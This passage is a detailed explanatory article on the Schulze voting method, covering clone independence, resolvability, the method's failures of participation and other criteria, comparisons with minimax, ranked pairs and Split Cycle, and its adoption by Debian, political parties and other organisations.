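Clones are candidates whom every voter ranks next to one another, with no other candidate in between. Under plurality voting, they take votes from each other. Schulze describes a 1969 referendum on the name of the Canadian city now called Thunder Bay. Opinion polls had shown a majority for "The Lakehead" over "Thunder Bay", but the ballot also included "Lakehead". "Thunder Bay" won with 15,870 votes, although "Lakehead" received 15,302 and "The Lakehead" 8,377, a combined 23,679. Referendums are especially vulnerable because drafting a near-copy of a proposal is much easier than finding a near-copy of a popular candidate.

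People do try it with candidates, however. In a 2020 election to the Florida State Senate, opponents of the incumbent, José Javier Rodríguez, put forward a candidate called Alex Rodríguez, who received 2.96% of the vote. The incumbent lost by 48.51% to 48.53%.

Clones can also cause harm without splitting any votes, as the following election with 27 voters shows:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 8 | a b c |
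| 7 | b c a |
| 6 | c a b |
| 2 | a c b |
| 2 | b a c |
| 2 | c b a |

Candidate a beats b by 5, b beats c by 7, and c beats a by 3. Minimax elects a, whose worst defeat is the smallest. The Schulze rule also elects a, who has paths of strength 5 to both b and c, while their paths to a have strength 3.

Three clones, a1, a2 and a3, now replace a. In a's place on the ballot, nine voters rank them a1 a2 a3, another nine rank them a2 a3 a1, and the last nine rank them a3 a1 a2. Each clone still beats b by 5 and loses to c by 3. But a1 now beats a2, a2 beats a3, and a3 beats a1, each by 18 votes to 9.

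| Candidate | Worst defeat before | Worst defeat after |
|---|---|---|
| a, or each of its clones | 3, against c | 9, against another clone |
| b | 5, against a | 5, against each clone |
| c | 7, against b | 7, against b |

Minimax now elects b, even though all three clones beat b and no voter has changed their mind about a, b or c. The clones lose only because their defeats against one another are larger than any of b's.

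Under the Schulze rule, the three clones tie for first place, and the tie-breaker picks one of them. The margins of 9 among the clones do not change the strengths between clones and outsiders, which are still 5 and 3. A path from a1 to b may pass through other clones first, but it must eventually leave the group, and no arrow out of the group is stronger than 5. A path from b to a1 goes through c and enters the group through an arrow of strength 3, whichever clone it reaches first.

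The general proof uses the same idea in both directions. In any path through a in the original election, we can replace a with any one of the clones without changing the path's strength. In any path through the clones in the new election, we can replace everything from the first clone to the last with a. The arrows into and out of the group have the same strength as the corresponding arrows for a, and dropping the arrows in between cannot weaken the path. Every strength that involves an outsider is therefore the same in both elections.

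Therefore, an outsider wins in the new election exactly when they won in the old one, and at least one clone wins exactly when a did. This holds for any measure of strength. In the final ranking, no outsider can come between two clones, because each outsider has the same result against all of them. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting. The complete case* (2009) includes this ranking condition in its definition of clone consistency. The paper's argument for the axiom is that if a candidate deserves to win when standing alone, one of that candidate's clones should win when several stand.

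The theorem applies only to exact clones. In a real election, a few voters will rank someone else between two similar candidates. Each such ballot changes the margins slightly, and no path strength can change by more than the largest change in any margin. A few of these ballots therefore won't change a clear result, though they may change a close one.

An organisation can also lose clone independence by breaking ties badly. Suppose a and b tie in a two-candidate election, and three clones who beat one another in a cycle of equal margins replace a. All four candidates then tie, and drawing lots among them raises b's chance of losing from one half to three quarters. With Schulze's method, the first ballot with a preference between b and the clones decides, so the chance remains one half. An exception is unavoidable when every voter ranks b and all the clones as equals, because any rule that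 treats candidates alike must then give each the same chance.

*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) defines a stricter form of clone independence that the Schulze rule fails. Ranked pairs and the single transferable vote satisfy it because their counts proceed in natural rounds, while the Schulze rule compares path strengths in no particular order.

### Which of the clones wins

Clone independence leaves open which clone should win, whereas composition consistency requires the winning clone to be the one who would win an election held among the clones alone.

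The path comparison by itself does not satisfy this axiom. If two clones, a1 and a2, replace a in the 27-voter election, and 14 voters prefer a1 while 13 prefer a2, then a1 wins an election between the two. In the full election, the direct arrow from a1 to a2 has a strength of only 1, but a path of strength 3 runs through b and c from each clone to the other. The clones therefore tie, and the majority for a1 has no effect.

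Schulze acknowledges this failure and claims composition consistency only for the version of the rule with full tie-breaking, which has a step for such cases. Here the tie arises because c's arrows to a1 and a2 are equally strong. The procedure first counts the election among the clones alone, which puts a1 above a2. It then treats c's arrow to a2 as the stronger of the two, so a1 has the stronger path and wins. Without this step, a2 could win by chance. Drawing a random ballot to compare c's two arrows would not prevent this, since every voter ranks the clones side by side and so agrees with both arrows or with neither.

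Contradictory statements about whether the Schulze rule is composition consistent usually refer to different versions of the rule. A program that computes path strengths and then draws lots is not composition consistent.

The main positive result for ranked pairs also depends on the tie-breaker. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) obtains it for a version that uses one designated voter's ranking to order pairwise results of equal size. That voter has more influence than the others, whereas Schulze's random order of ballots gives every voter the same chance of deciding.

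### Reversing every ballot

The Schulze rule satisfies reversal symmetry, which requires the final ranking to reverse if every voter reverses their ballot. Reversing the ballots reverses every arrow without changing its strength, so each path from a to b becomes an equally strong path from b to a. The two elections can have the same set of winners only if all candidates tie.

Minimax lacks this property. Suppose b beats c by 7, c beats d by 5 and d beats b by 3, while all three beat a by 1. Candidate a is the Condorcet loser, but minimax elects a because a's defeats are the smallest. If every voter reverses their ballot, a beats everyone and minimax elects a again. The Schulze rule ranks the candidates b, c, d, a before the reversal and a, d, c, b after it.

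### Resolvability

A rule that often produced ties would leave many elections to chance. Schulze argues that a president chosen by lot would lack legitimacy, and that the losing side in a referendum decided that way would immediately demand another vote.

Resolvability has two versions, which *Split Cycle* (2020) calls asymptotic and single-voter resolvability. The asymptotic version is the result, mentioned earlier with tie-breaking, that ties become vanishingly rare as the electorate grows. *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (2024) calls a ranking "top-heavy" if one candidate has the stronger path against each of the others, which is always the case when no two arrows are equally strong.

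Single-voter resolvability concerns elections that do end in a tie. For each of the tied winners, there must be a ballot that would make that candidate the only winner if one more voter cast it. Schulze's proof shows how to construct this ballot for a winner a. It ranks a first and orders the others by two rules:

- On a's strongest paths, each candidate comes below the one before them.
- If two candidates have paths of different strengths to a, the one with the stronger path comes higher.

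The eight-voter election ended in a tie between a and b, with a beating b by 2, b beating c by 4 and c beating a by 2. The strongest path from a runs through b to c, so the ballot that helps a is a b c. Adding it changes the margins to 3, 5 and 1, and a wins alone. The strongest path from b runs through c to a, so adding the ballot b c a instead changes the margins to 1, 5 and 3, and b wins alone.

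The two rules never conflict. If e comes just before f on one of a's strongest paths, the arrow from e to f is at least as strong as a's path to f. That path is at least as strong as f's path to a, because a is a winner. So e has a path to a through f that is at least as strong as f's path to a, and the second rule never requires f to be above e.

The first rule strengthens every arrow on a's paths, so S(a,g) rises for each rival g. The group made up of a and everyone whose path to a was stronger than S(a,g) before the new ballot does not include g. No arrow into this group was stronger than the old S(a,g), since otherwise the candidate at its start would have had a strong enough path to a to belong to the group. The new ballot ranks the whole group above everyone else, which weakens all these arrows. Every path from g to a must use one of them, so S(g,a) is now below the old S(a,g), and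 a wins alone.

Under margins, Schulze adds the converse, so the winners are exactly the candidates who could win alone if one more ballot counted with an arbitrarily small weight. A manipulator can also use the construction to work out how to vote.

### Keeping overruled majorities small

When majorities form a cycle, minimax is designed to overrule only small ones. It compares candidates by their worst defeats, which is why adding clones can change the winner. The Schulze rule applies a similar idea to groups of candidates.

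A group's worst defeat is the largest margin by which an outsider beats a member. Among all groups that leave out at least one candidate, the minimax set contains every candidate who belongs to a group with the smallest worst defeat. In the 27-voter election with three clones, the worst defeat is 9 for each clone alone but only 3 for the three together, because c is the only outsider who beats any of them. It is also 3 for the three clones together with b, and no group has a smaller one. The minimax set therefore contains the clones and b. Before the cloning, it contained a and b.

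The Schulze winner always belongs to the minimax set, because each candidate in the set has a stronger path to any candidate outside it than that candidate has back. Let t be the lowest figure, and let a be in the set and b outside it. Then a belongs to a group with figure t that does not include b. Every path from b to a must enter that group, so its strength is at most t. To build a stronger path from a to b, start with a and repeatedly add the candidate at the end of the strongest arrow leading out of the candidates collected so far. Until b is added, the remaining candidates form a group that contains b, and its figure is above t because b is not in the minimax set. Each arrow used is therefore stronger than t, and so is the resulting path from a to b.

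Schulze goes further and shows that S(a,b) equals the lowest figure among all the groups that include b but not a, so the whole rule can be defined without mentioning paths. Schulze describes the idea behind the rule as putting clone independence first and small worst defeats second.

A prudent rule never overrules a majority larger than the strength of the strongest cycle, where a cycle's strength is that of its weakest arrow. Every ranking must overrule at least one majority of that size or larger, because no ranking can agree with every arrow in a cycle. In the 45-voter election, the strongest cycle runs from b to d to c and back to b, with margins of 21, 11 and 13, so the limit is 11. The final ranking, e a c b d, overrules three majorities: c over e by 3, b over a by 5 and d over c by 11. It respects all four majorities above 11.

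If a beats b by more than the limit, no path from b back to a can also be stronger than the limit, because it would complete a cycle stronger than the strongest one. So S(b,a) is at most the limit, and a ranks above b.

### Adding and removing candidates

The Condorcet criterion concerns contests between two candidates. In a country with three strong parties, a candidate who wins every three-way contest may seem to have an equally good claim to be elected. The mathematician Donald Saari used this idea to challenge the criterion, asking why the winner of every two-way contest should be elected if another candidate can win every three-way contest and a third every four-way contest.

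The Schulze rule satisfies k-consistency for every k from 2 upwards: a candidate who is the sole winner of every k-candidate contest they enter is also the sole winner of the full election. Schulze proves this by showing that if a is not the sole winner of the full election, there is a group of k candidates, including a, in which a is not the sole winner either. Some rival b then has a path to a that is at least as strong as a's path to b. If the shortest such path has at most k candidates, the group consists of all of them plus any others needed to reach k. If it is longer, the group consists of the first k−2 candidates on the path, the last one before a, and a. Because the path has no shortcuts, a's path to that last candidate within the group cannot be stronger than that candidate's path to a. Four variants of k-consistency cover tied winners, groups of candidates and losers. With k equal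 to 2, they include the Smith and Condorcet loser criteria.

A winner can also keep winning when rivals withdraw, as long as they withdraw in a suitable order. The strongest paths from a winner form a tree. If a candidate at the end of a branch withdraws, the winner's other paths remain intact, and the rivals' paths cannot become stronger. In the 45-voter election, e's strongest paths run through d, c and b to a, so e keeps winning if a, b and c withdraw in that order. In an election with three or more candidates, every loser has at least one rival who could withdraw without making that loser a winner.

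Adding a candidate e whom no voter prefers to b cannot turn b from a loser into a winner. Since b does at least as well as e against every other candidate, any path from b through e can be replaced by one at least as strong that goes directly from b to the candidate after e. Adding e may still change the winner from one candidate to another.

Munger objected in 2023 that if the winner drops out, the runner-up can fall to last place. Schulze proves that this is impossible if "runner-up" means a candidate who loses only to the winner, and "last place" means losing to everyone who remains. Suppose that a wins and that b, the runner-up, would come last without a. Then b's strongest paths to all the others start with the arrow from b to a, and the strongest paths between a and b are the direct arrows. Since a has the stronger path, a beats b head to head, so all of b's strongest paths start with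 a defeat. A direct win or tie against a third candidate would give b a better path, so b must lose to everyone else head to head. But then each of them would have the stronger path against b even with a in the race, so b could not have been the runner-up.

Ties can leave more than one complete ranking as a possible result. If two rankings are both possible, so is every ranking that keeps the orderings they share, because the possible results are all the rankings consistent with the path comparisons. This makes a small change in the ballots less likely to turn one ranking into a very different one.

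### Guarantees that depend on margins or winning votes

Two criteria for incomplete ballots are in tension. The first, Woodall's plurality criterion, requires that candidate b not win if more voters rank candidate a strictly first than rank b above at least one other candidate.

The Schulze rule satisfies this criterion when it measures strength by winning votes. The arrow from a to b has at least as many supporters as there are voters who rank a first. Any path from b starts with an arrow whose supporters all rank b above someone, and fewer voters do that than rank a first. The rule also satisfies the criterion when it measures strength by losing votes.

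Under margins it can fail. Suppose that six voters rank only a, five rank b c a, and three rank only c. Candidate a has six first places, while only five voters rank b above anyone. The pairwise results are as follows:

| Comparison | Votes | Margin | Winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 6 to 5 | 1 | 6 |
| b over c | 5 to 3 | 2 | 5 |
| c over a | 8 to 6 | 2 | 8 |

Under margins, b has the smallest defeat and wins. Under winning votes, c wins.

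The second criterion, symmetric completion, requires a rule to treat a ballot with equal ranks as an even mixture of all the rankings that break those ties. A ballot that ranks only c, with a and b tied below, would count as half a vote for c a b and half for c b a. This makes no difference under margins, because the two halves cancel out in the comparison between a and b, but it can change the result under winning votes. In the nine-voter election used earlier to compare the two measures, winning votes elected b. Splitting the three ballots that rank only c in this way makes every ballot complete, so the two measures agree and c wins.

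No measure of strength can satisfy both symmetric completion and Woodall's criterion. In the election with 14 voters, completing the ballots leaves the margins at 1, 2 and 2, and b wins under every measure. Symmetric completion therefore requires b to win with the original ballots too, but that result would violate Woodall's criterion. An organisation that lets voters leave candidates unranked has to decide which criterion it values more.

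Schulze proves that reversal cancellation also holds under margins. Adding a ballot together with its reverse doesn't change the result, because the two cancel out in every margin. Under winning votes, such a pair can change the winner, as the nine-voter election shows. If one new voter ranks a first and the others equal, and another ranks b and c equal first and a last, a's win over b goes from 4–2 to 5–3. That makes it stronger than b's 5–4 win over c, and the winner changes from b to c.

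### Is it the only rule with these properties?

Characterising a rule means finding a set of axioms that only that rule satisfies. An organisation could then see exactly which principles commit it to the rule. Nobody appears to have published a characterisation of the Schulze rule.

Split Cycle, a close relative of the Schulze rule, does have an axiomatic characterization. It discards the smallest majority in every majority cycle and elects every candidate with no remaining defeats. Holliday and Pacuit showed that any rule that satisfies five standard axioms and a sixth, Coherent IIA, must elect every candidate that Split Cycle elects. Coherent IIA weakens Kenneth Arrow's requirement that the result between two candidates should not depend on the others. Ding and colleagues (2022), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle*, added two more axioms and proved that Split Cycle is the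 only rule that satisfies them all.

Every Schulze winner is also a Split Cycle winner. If a's win over b is not the smallest win in any cycle, then every path from b back to a is weaker than that win, so b cannot be a Schulze winner. The converse fails in the 45-voter election, where Split Cycle discards both of a's defeats and elects a along with e, while the Schulze rule elects only e. The Schulze rule therefore violates at least one of the six axioms in Holliday and Pacuit's theorem.

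The Schulze rule can also be derived from more general principles. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) develops a procedure for voting on logically connected statements. Here the statements have the form "x is better than y", and they are connected because if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. If every voter compares every pair of candidates, the procedure gives the same result as the Schulze rule, apart from the treatment of ties. This gives a reason for comparing paths, but it does not identify a list of desirable properties that only rules that compare paths can satisfy.

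## What the rule does not guarantee, and how rival rules compare

Some of the Schulze rule's failures are common to every Condorcet method, so they give no reason to prefer a different Condorcet method. Its other failures are avoidable, and these distinguish it from its closest rivals.

### Voters who do better by staying home

A rule satisfies participation if nobody gets a better result by staying home than by casting an honest ballot. Schulze shows that the rule fails this test with an election based on an idea of Blake Cretney's. It has six candidates and 19 voters:

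| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a d e b c f |
| 3 | b f e c d a |
| 4 | c a b f d e |
| 1 | d b c e f a |
| 4 | d e f a b c |
| 2 | e c b d f a |
| 2 | f a c d b e |

Candidate a wins. Now two more people vote, both with the ranking a e f c b d. Their votes change the winner from a, their favourite, to d, whom they ranked last.

The rankings in the middle of their ballots cause this. Before they voted, a's strongest path to d was a → b → c → d, with margins of 7, 3 and 3, while d's strongest path to a had a strength of only 1. The new ballots rank c above b, which cuts b's win over c from 3 to 1 and leaves no path from a to d stronger than 1. The new ballots also rank e above f, which raises e's win over f from 1 to 3 and gives d the path d → e → f → a, with margins of 7, 3 and 3.

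Switching to another Condorcet method would not remove the no-show paradox. In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that no Condorcet method that always names a single winner satisfies participation for four or more candidates and at least 25 voters. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) shows that, with four candidates, some such method avoids the paradox for up to 11 voters, but none does for 12 or more.

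A logical formula can express whether any voting rule always elects a single winner, elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and satisfies participation. The formula has one variable for each pair of a weighted majority graph and a candidate, which is true if the rule elects that candidate for that graph. For 11 voters, a program for solving such formulas found a rule that meets all three conditions, in a look-up table that gives the winner for each of 1,204,215 graphs. For 12 voters, no rule meets all three, and the program's output led to a short proof that can be checked by hand.

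Allowing ties only raises the number of voters at which the paradox becomes unavoidable. That number is 17 if voters judge a tie by the best of the tied candidates and 14 if they judge it by the worst.

Elections with three candidates are an exception. Moulin showed that minimax then satisfies participation if a fixed order of the candidates breaks ties. The Schulze rule elects the same candidates as minimax in these elections, so it also satisfies participation with that tie-breaker.

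### Support that makes a candidate lose

The two late voters ranked a first, yet their votes made a lose. The rule therefore violates positive involvement, which requires that a winner still win after new voters join who all rank that candidate first. The example also shows that the rule violates negative involvement, which requires that a loser still lose after new voters join who all rank that candidate last.

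Minimax is Condorcet consistent and avoids these two failures, so they don't follow from Condorcet consistency. If k new voters rank candidate *a* first, *a*'s worst defeat shrinks by k, and every other candidate's shrinks by at most k. Split Cycle avoids the failures for a similar reason. Under that rule, a candidate eliminates a rival only if the candidate's direct win over the rival is larger than the strength of every path back. Each new ballot that ranks *a* first reduces every direct win over *a* by 1 and weakens *a*'s paths by at most 1. The Schulze rule compares paths in both directions, and a new ballot can strengthen a rival's path to *a* while weakening *a*'s path to the rival.

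In *Split Cycle*, Holliday and Pacuit argue that these failures matter more than the failure of participation. They say that every reasonable rule sometimes rewards strategic behaviour, so an incentive to stay home is not a special defect. But a ballot that ranks a candidate first is unambiguous support for that candidate, so they think it is a mistake for a rule to count it as a reason to reject them. This would be a flaw even if every voter always turned out and voted honestly.

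It is hard to measure how often this happens. A single ballot rarely changes a large election, and there are too many possible groups of voters to test them all, so Holliday and Pacuit left the measurement to later work.

### Combining districts

Reinforcement requires that a candidate who wins in each of two districts also win when the ballots are counted together. The Schulze rule can violate this with 15 voters:

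| District | Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| North | 4 | a b c |
| North | 3 | b c a |
| North | 3 | c a b |
| South | 3 | a c b |
| South | 2 | c a b |

In the north, a beats b by 4, b beats c by 4, and c beats a by 2. Candidate a has the smallest defeat and wins. In the south, a beats both rivals. In the combined count, however, c beats both a and b by eight votes to seven, so c is the Condorcet winner.

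A similar construction works against every Condorcet method. Suppose one district has two voters who rank a b c, two who rank b c a and two who rank c a b, and the method elects a. It also elects a in a second district with two a c b ballots and one c a b ballot, but c is the Condorcet winner when the districts are combined. If the method elects b or c in the first district, the same argument applies with the letters rotated.

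Rules that add up points, such as plurality voting, satisfy reinforcement. An organisation that uses the Schulze rule can still let local branches count their own ballots, since pairwise counts from different branches can be added together. But it should not declare a national winner from local victories.

### Harming a favourite by ranking others

Later-no-harm requires that voters never hurt a candidate by ranking further candidates below that one. Suppose four voters rank only a, four rank b a c, one ranks c b a, and five rank only c. Candidate b beats a by 5 to 4, c beats b by 6 to 4, and a beats c by 8 to 6. The weakest win is b's over a, whether measured by margin or by winning votes, so a wins the election.

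If the four voters who ranked only a add b as their second choice, b beats c by 8 to 6. This makes b the Condorcet winner, so the four voters' favourite, a, loses.

No Condorcet method can prevent this either. Suppose two voters rank only a, two rank only b and two rank only c, while one ranks a b c, one b c a and one c a b. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, all by 4 to 3. If the rule elects a, the two voters who ranked only a can add c in second place. Then c beats b by 5 to 4 and still beats a, so the rule must elect c. The cycle is symmetrical, so the same thing can happen if the rule elects b or c.

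The single transferable vote satisfies later-no-harm, because a voter's lower choices count only after the higher ones are eliminated. Under a Condorcet method, by contrast, a campaign may have reason to ask its supporters to rank only one candidate.

### Losing candidates who change the winner

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the result between two candidates to depend only on how voters rank those two. Any rule that decides two-candidate elections by majority violates it when three candidates form a cycle. Whoever wins the election, a majority prefers one of the other two candidates to the winner, and that candidate would win if the third withdrew.

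The local version asks for less. If the candidate who finishes first or last in the final ranking withdraws, the others must stay in the same order. The Schulze rule fails this too, as the first example in Schulze's paper shows:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 8 | a c d b |
| 2 | b a d c |
| 4 | c d b a |
| 4 | d b a c |
| 3 | d c b a |

The margins are all different: d beats b by 17, c beats b by 9, a beats c by 7, b beats a by 5, c beats d by 3, and d beats a by 1. The Schulze ranking is d, a, c, b. Candidate d ranks above a because the path d → b → a has strength 5, while a → c → d has strength 3.

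If b, who came last, withdraws, d loses that path and has only its direct win over a, by 1. The remaining three are then ranked a, c, d, so d falls from first place to last.

Holliday and Pacuit would not call b a spoiler here, because a majority prefers b to a. Under their definition in *Split Cycle*, a candidate e spoils the election for a if a would win without e, a majority prefers a to e, and neither of them wins when e runs. They included the majority condition because the definition would otherwise count reasonable outcomes in ordinary three-candidate cycles as spoiled.

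The Schulze rule fails even this narrower test. Schulze gives an election with 13 voters, before and after e joins:

| Voters | Without e | With e |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | a c d b | a e c d b |
| 2 | b c d a | b c d a e |
| 4 | b d a c | b d a e c |
| 2 | c d a b | c d a b e |

Without e, a beats c by 5, c beats d by 5 and d beats a by 3, while all three beat b by 1. Candidate a wins, and b is the Condorcet loser. Candidate e then joins, and every voter ranks e below a. But b beats e by 3 and e beats c by 5, which creates the path b → e → c → d → a with strength 3. No path to b is stronger than 1, so b now wins.

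Adding e changes the winner from a to a candidate who had lost to all three original rivals. Nobody prefers e to a, so the example also shows that adding a unanimously inferior candidate can change the winner. Ranked pairs elects a with or without e, although it fails the same spoiler test in other elections.

Several of these failures distinguish the Schulze rule from its rivals. The table below draws on the comparison in *Split Cycle*. Stability for winners, a stricter form of the spoiler test, requires that if candidate a would win without candidate e, and a majority prefers a to e, then a is still among the winners when e runs.

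| Property | Schulze | Ranked pairs | Minimax | Split Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of clones | yes | depends on tie-breaking | no | yes |
| Never elects a Condorcet loser | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Resolvability | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Positive and negative involvement | no | no | yes | yes |
| Immunity to spoilers | no | no | yes | yes |
| Stability for winners | no | no | no | yes |

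### Ranked pairs

In the 21-voter election, ranked pairs starts with the largest margins and accepts d's win over b, c's over b and a's over c. It skips b's win over a, which would complete a cycle with a → c → b. It then accepts c's win over d and skips d's win over a, which would complete a cycle with a → c → d. The final ranking is a, c, d, b, so a wins instead of d.

Both rules overrule b's 5-vote win over a. The Schulze rule also overrules c's 3-vote win over d, whereas ranked pairs also overrules d's 1-vote win over a, so ranked pairs overrules the smaller majorities.

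Supporters of ranked pairs can also object to the Schulze rule's reason for placing d above c. The path d → b → a → c uses b's win over a, but the Schulze ranking places a above b. Whenever ranked pairs overrules a majority, there is an opposing chain of majorities at least as large, all of which the final ranking respects.

The case for the Schulze rule concerns the winner rather than the whole ranking. The largest majority against d preferred c by 3, while the largest against a preferred b by 5. Schulze compares the two rules on 18 criteria and finds that they differ on only one, the requirement to elect a member of the minimax set. In this example, that set contains only d.

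That list leaves out local independence of irrelevant alternatives, which ranked pairs satisfies when no margins are equal. Ranked pairs never accepts a win for the last-placed candidate or a defeat of the first-placed candidate, so neither can cause it to skip a result between other candidates. An organisation that publishes full rankings and expects candidates to withdraw after the count has a good reason to prefer ranked pairs. Ranked pairs is also harder to manipulate in some ways.

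Ties are a weakness of Ranked Pairs, because the order in which it processes equal margins can change the winner. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) notes that finding every candidate who could win under some order is NP-complete, so its simulations also include a version that breaks ties in a fixed way. Finding all the tied winners under the Schulze rule takes polynomial time.

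### Minimax

Minimax is the easiest of these rules to explain. It also agrees with the Schulze rule more often than ranked pairs does. Schulze cites these results from random simulations by Wright in 2009:

| Rules that agree | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 5 candidates | 6 candidates | 7 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze and minimax | 100% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Schulze and ranked pairs | 100% | 98.5% | 96.0% | 93.0% | 90.0% |
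| Ranked pairs and minimax | 100% | 98.2% | 95.3% | 92.3% | 89.1% |

Schulze also ran a million tests for each number of candidates, generating the pairwise results directly instead of drawing ballots. The Schulze rule agreed with minimax in 95.0% of tests with four candidates, 91.8% with eight and 98.4% with 50. Its agreement with ranked pairs fell from 86.6% with four candidates to 19.8% with 50. When pairwise results are random, elections with many candidates almost never have a Condorcet winner, so these figures reflect how the rules treat cycles more than how often they would disagree in an ordinary election.

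Another of Schulze's examples, with six candidates and 97 voters, shows how minimax and the Schulze rule can disagree. Candidate c's worst defeat is by 15, against b, and b's is by 17, against d, so minimax elects c. But c's largest victory is only by 9, so no path from c can be stronger than 9. Candidate b beats c directly and has a path of strength 19 to d, which outweighs the defeat by 17. The Schulze rule elects b. Unlike minimax, which uses only the defeats a candidate suffers, the Schulze rule also takes into account the candidate's paths back to those who defeated it. Ranked pairs elects a third candidate, f.

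Minimax nearly always elects the same winner as Schulze, and it also satisfies positive involvement and immunity to spoilers. But when the two rules disagree, minimax can choose badly. In the 13-voter election without e, it elects b, the Condorcet loser. Minimax is also vulnerable to clones. High agreement in random elections offers little reassurance about clones, because a faction that nominates several similar candidates does so deliberately.

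### Split Cycle

Under the Schulze rule, d can eliminate a if d has the stronger path, even if a majority prefers a to d. Under Split Cycle, d must beat a directly, by more than the strength of a's strongest path back. In the 21-voter election, d beats a by only 1 and a has a path of strength 3 to d, so d doesn't eliminate a. Candidate b doesn't either, because it beats a by 5 and a's path to b through c has strength 7. Split Cycle elects both a, the ranked pairs winner, and d, the Schulze winner.

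Every Schulze winner and every ranked pairs winner is also a Split Cycle winner. Holliday and Pacuit present Split Cycle, their own rule, partly as a compromise between supporters of the other two.

They object mainly to the way the Schulze rule lets one candidate defeat another indirectly. In one of their examples, d beats a by 2, but a has a path to d through f and e with a margin of 4 at each step, so the Schulze rule lets a eliminate d. They doubt that anyone could justify this to d's supporters, who won the direct comparison. If the same voters kept their preferences between a and d but ranked the other candidates so that there were no cycles, d would defeat a. They accept that a rule may disregard a majority preference because of a cycle, but not that it may let the candidate who lost the direct comparison defeat the one who won it.

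Split Cycle gives up resolvability in exchange. In the 21-voter election it leaves two winners even though no two margins are equal, and the probability of such ties does not approach zero as the electorate grows. An organisation that adopts Split Cycle will therefore sometimes need a tie-breaker, such as a lottery or runoff, even in large elections. Holliday and Pacuit prove that both forms of resolvability conflict with stability for winners, given one further weak axiom. Split Cycle can also elect a candidate outside the Schwartz set.

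Holliday and Pacuit reply that the Schulze rule often reaches its single winner by excluding a candidate who should have stayed in contention. In *Split Cycle*, they tested this on simulated elections in which the Schulze rule excluded at least one Split Cycle winner. With seven candidates and between 9 and 1,001 voters, the Schulze rule violated stability for winners in more than half of these elections. In a model where voters' rankings cluster around a common order, the share was nearly 100% with 101 voters. With six or seven candidates and 55 or 101 voters, the share for ranked pairs was about 85% when all rankings were equally likely and between 90% and 100% in the clustered model.

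These are shares of the elections in which the rules disagree, so they do not show how often a Schulze election has this problem. Holliday and Pacuit consider such overall rates a poor guide because nobody knows how likely each pattern of ballots is in real elections. They cite the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, where the single transferable vote failed to elect the Condorcet winner. The city later repealed the system, even though people often call such failures improbable.

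The choice between the two rules depends largely on how an organisation wants to resolve a close cycle. The Schulze rule almost always settles it from the ballots, but a losing candidate's presence may decide who wins. Split Cycle protects a winner from any new rival whom a majority ranks below that winner, but it may leave the final decision to a lottery or a second vote.

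## Adopting the rule: what software projects and political parties have done

Most organisations that have adopted a Condorcet method have chosen the Schulze rule. As of October 2026, Schulze counts more than 200 organisations that use it, with over four million members in total, and says that all other Condorcet methods combined have fewer users. Most of these organisations are private bodies such as software projects, political parties and student unions.

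### Who has adopted the rule

Debian, whose roughly one thousand volunteer developers maintain a free operating system, is the earliest adopter on Schulze's list. Raul Miller proposed changing the project's voting procedure in December 2000, and a committee then studied the alternatives. According to *RFD: Reviving Constitutional amendment*, a 2002 message to the project's mailing list, the committee made a clear recommendation on the voting method and a less clear one on supermajorities. Debian's *Constitutional Amendment* (2003) passed that June by 144 votes to 16. Debian calls the method Cloneproof Schwartz Sequential Dropping, after the procedure that cancels the weakest defeats, but in announcements it often uses just "the Condorcet method".

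The table gives some of the other dates and sizes on Schulze's list.

| Organisation | Adopted or used | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Debian | June 2003 | 1,000 members |
| Gentoo, a software project | May 2005 | 200 members |
| Wikimedia Foundation | 2008, 2009 and 2011 | 43,000 members |
| Ubuntu, a software project | July 2008 | 700 members |
| KDE, a software project | August 2008 | 150 members |
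| Pirate Party of Sweden | October 2009 | 1,800 members |
| Pirate Party of Germany | May 2010 | 6,000 members |
| Silla, a town in Spain | February 2016 | 20,000 inhabitants |
| Podemos, a Spanish party | January 2017 | 520,000 members |
| Volt Europa, a European party | June 2019 | 3,000 members |

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, is also on the list, but without a date. Silla, which uses the rule for referendums, is one of the few public authorities to have adopted it directly.

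Debian still uses the rule. In its 2026 leadership election, 347 of 1,039 developers voted (Giraud, *Debian Project Leader election 2026 is over, Sruthi Chandran elected!*, 2026). Sruthi Chandran, the only candidate, beat "None of the above" by 289 votes to 50 (Debian, *vote 001 results*, 2026).

An organisation that adopted the Schulze rule may no longer use it. Schulze's summary lists the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, among the adopters, but the last board election it lists is from 2011. Wikimedia then switched to a form of score voting, in which voters marked each candidate as support, neutral or oppose, and in 2021 it moved to the single transferable vote. For Gentoo, Ubuntu, KDE and the Swedish and German Pirate Parties, Schulze gives only the date of adoption, which doesn't show whether they still use the rule.

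### What the four million includes

Many organisations are on the list because they use a voting tool that applies the rule. One such tool is LiquidFeedback, an online platform where members draft, discuss and vote on proposals. It is the reason the list includes the Pirate Parties of Brazil, Mexico and Switzerland, Slow Food Germany, and Synaxon, a company with about 300 employees. Two projects, WeGovNow and CO3, use LiquidFeedback in their platforms for cities, so the list also includes Turin, Paris, Athens and the London Borough of Southwark, though none of them elects its council by the Schulze rule.

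Far more members belong to organisations that use other tools. Schulze lists dozens of Swedish organisations that use the tool VoteIT, including the national kennel club and several trade unions. Their listed memberships add up to about 2.25 million, more than half of the total. Another 670,000 or so belong to the Association for Computing Machinery, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the Internet Society, which are listed because they use the rule to manage conference reviewing. The IEEE also uses it to elect its conference chairs.

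The total therefore includes every member of an organisation that uses the rule somewhere, and most of them have probably never voted under it.

### Debian's written rule

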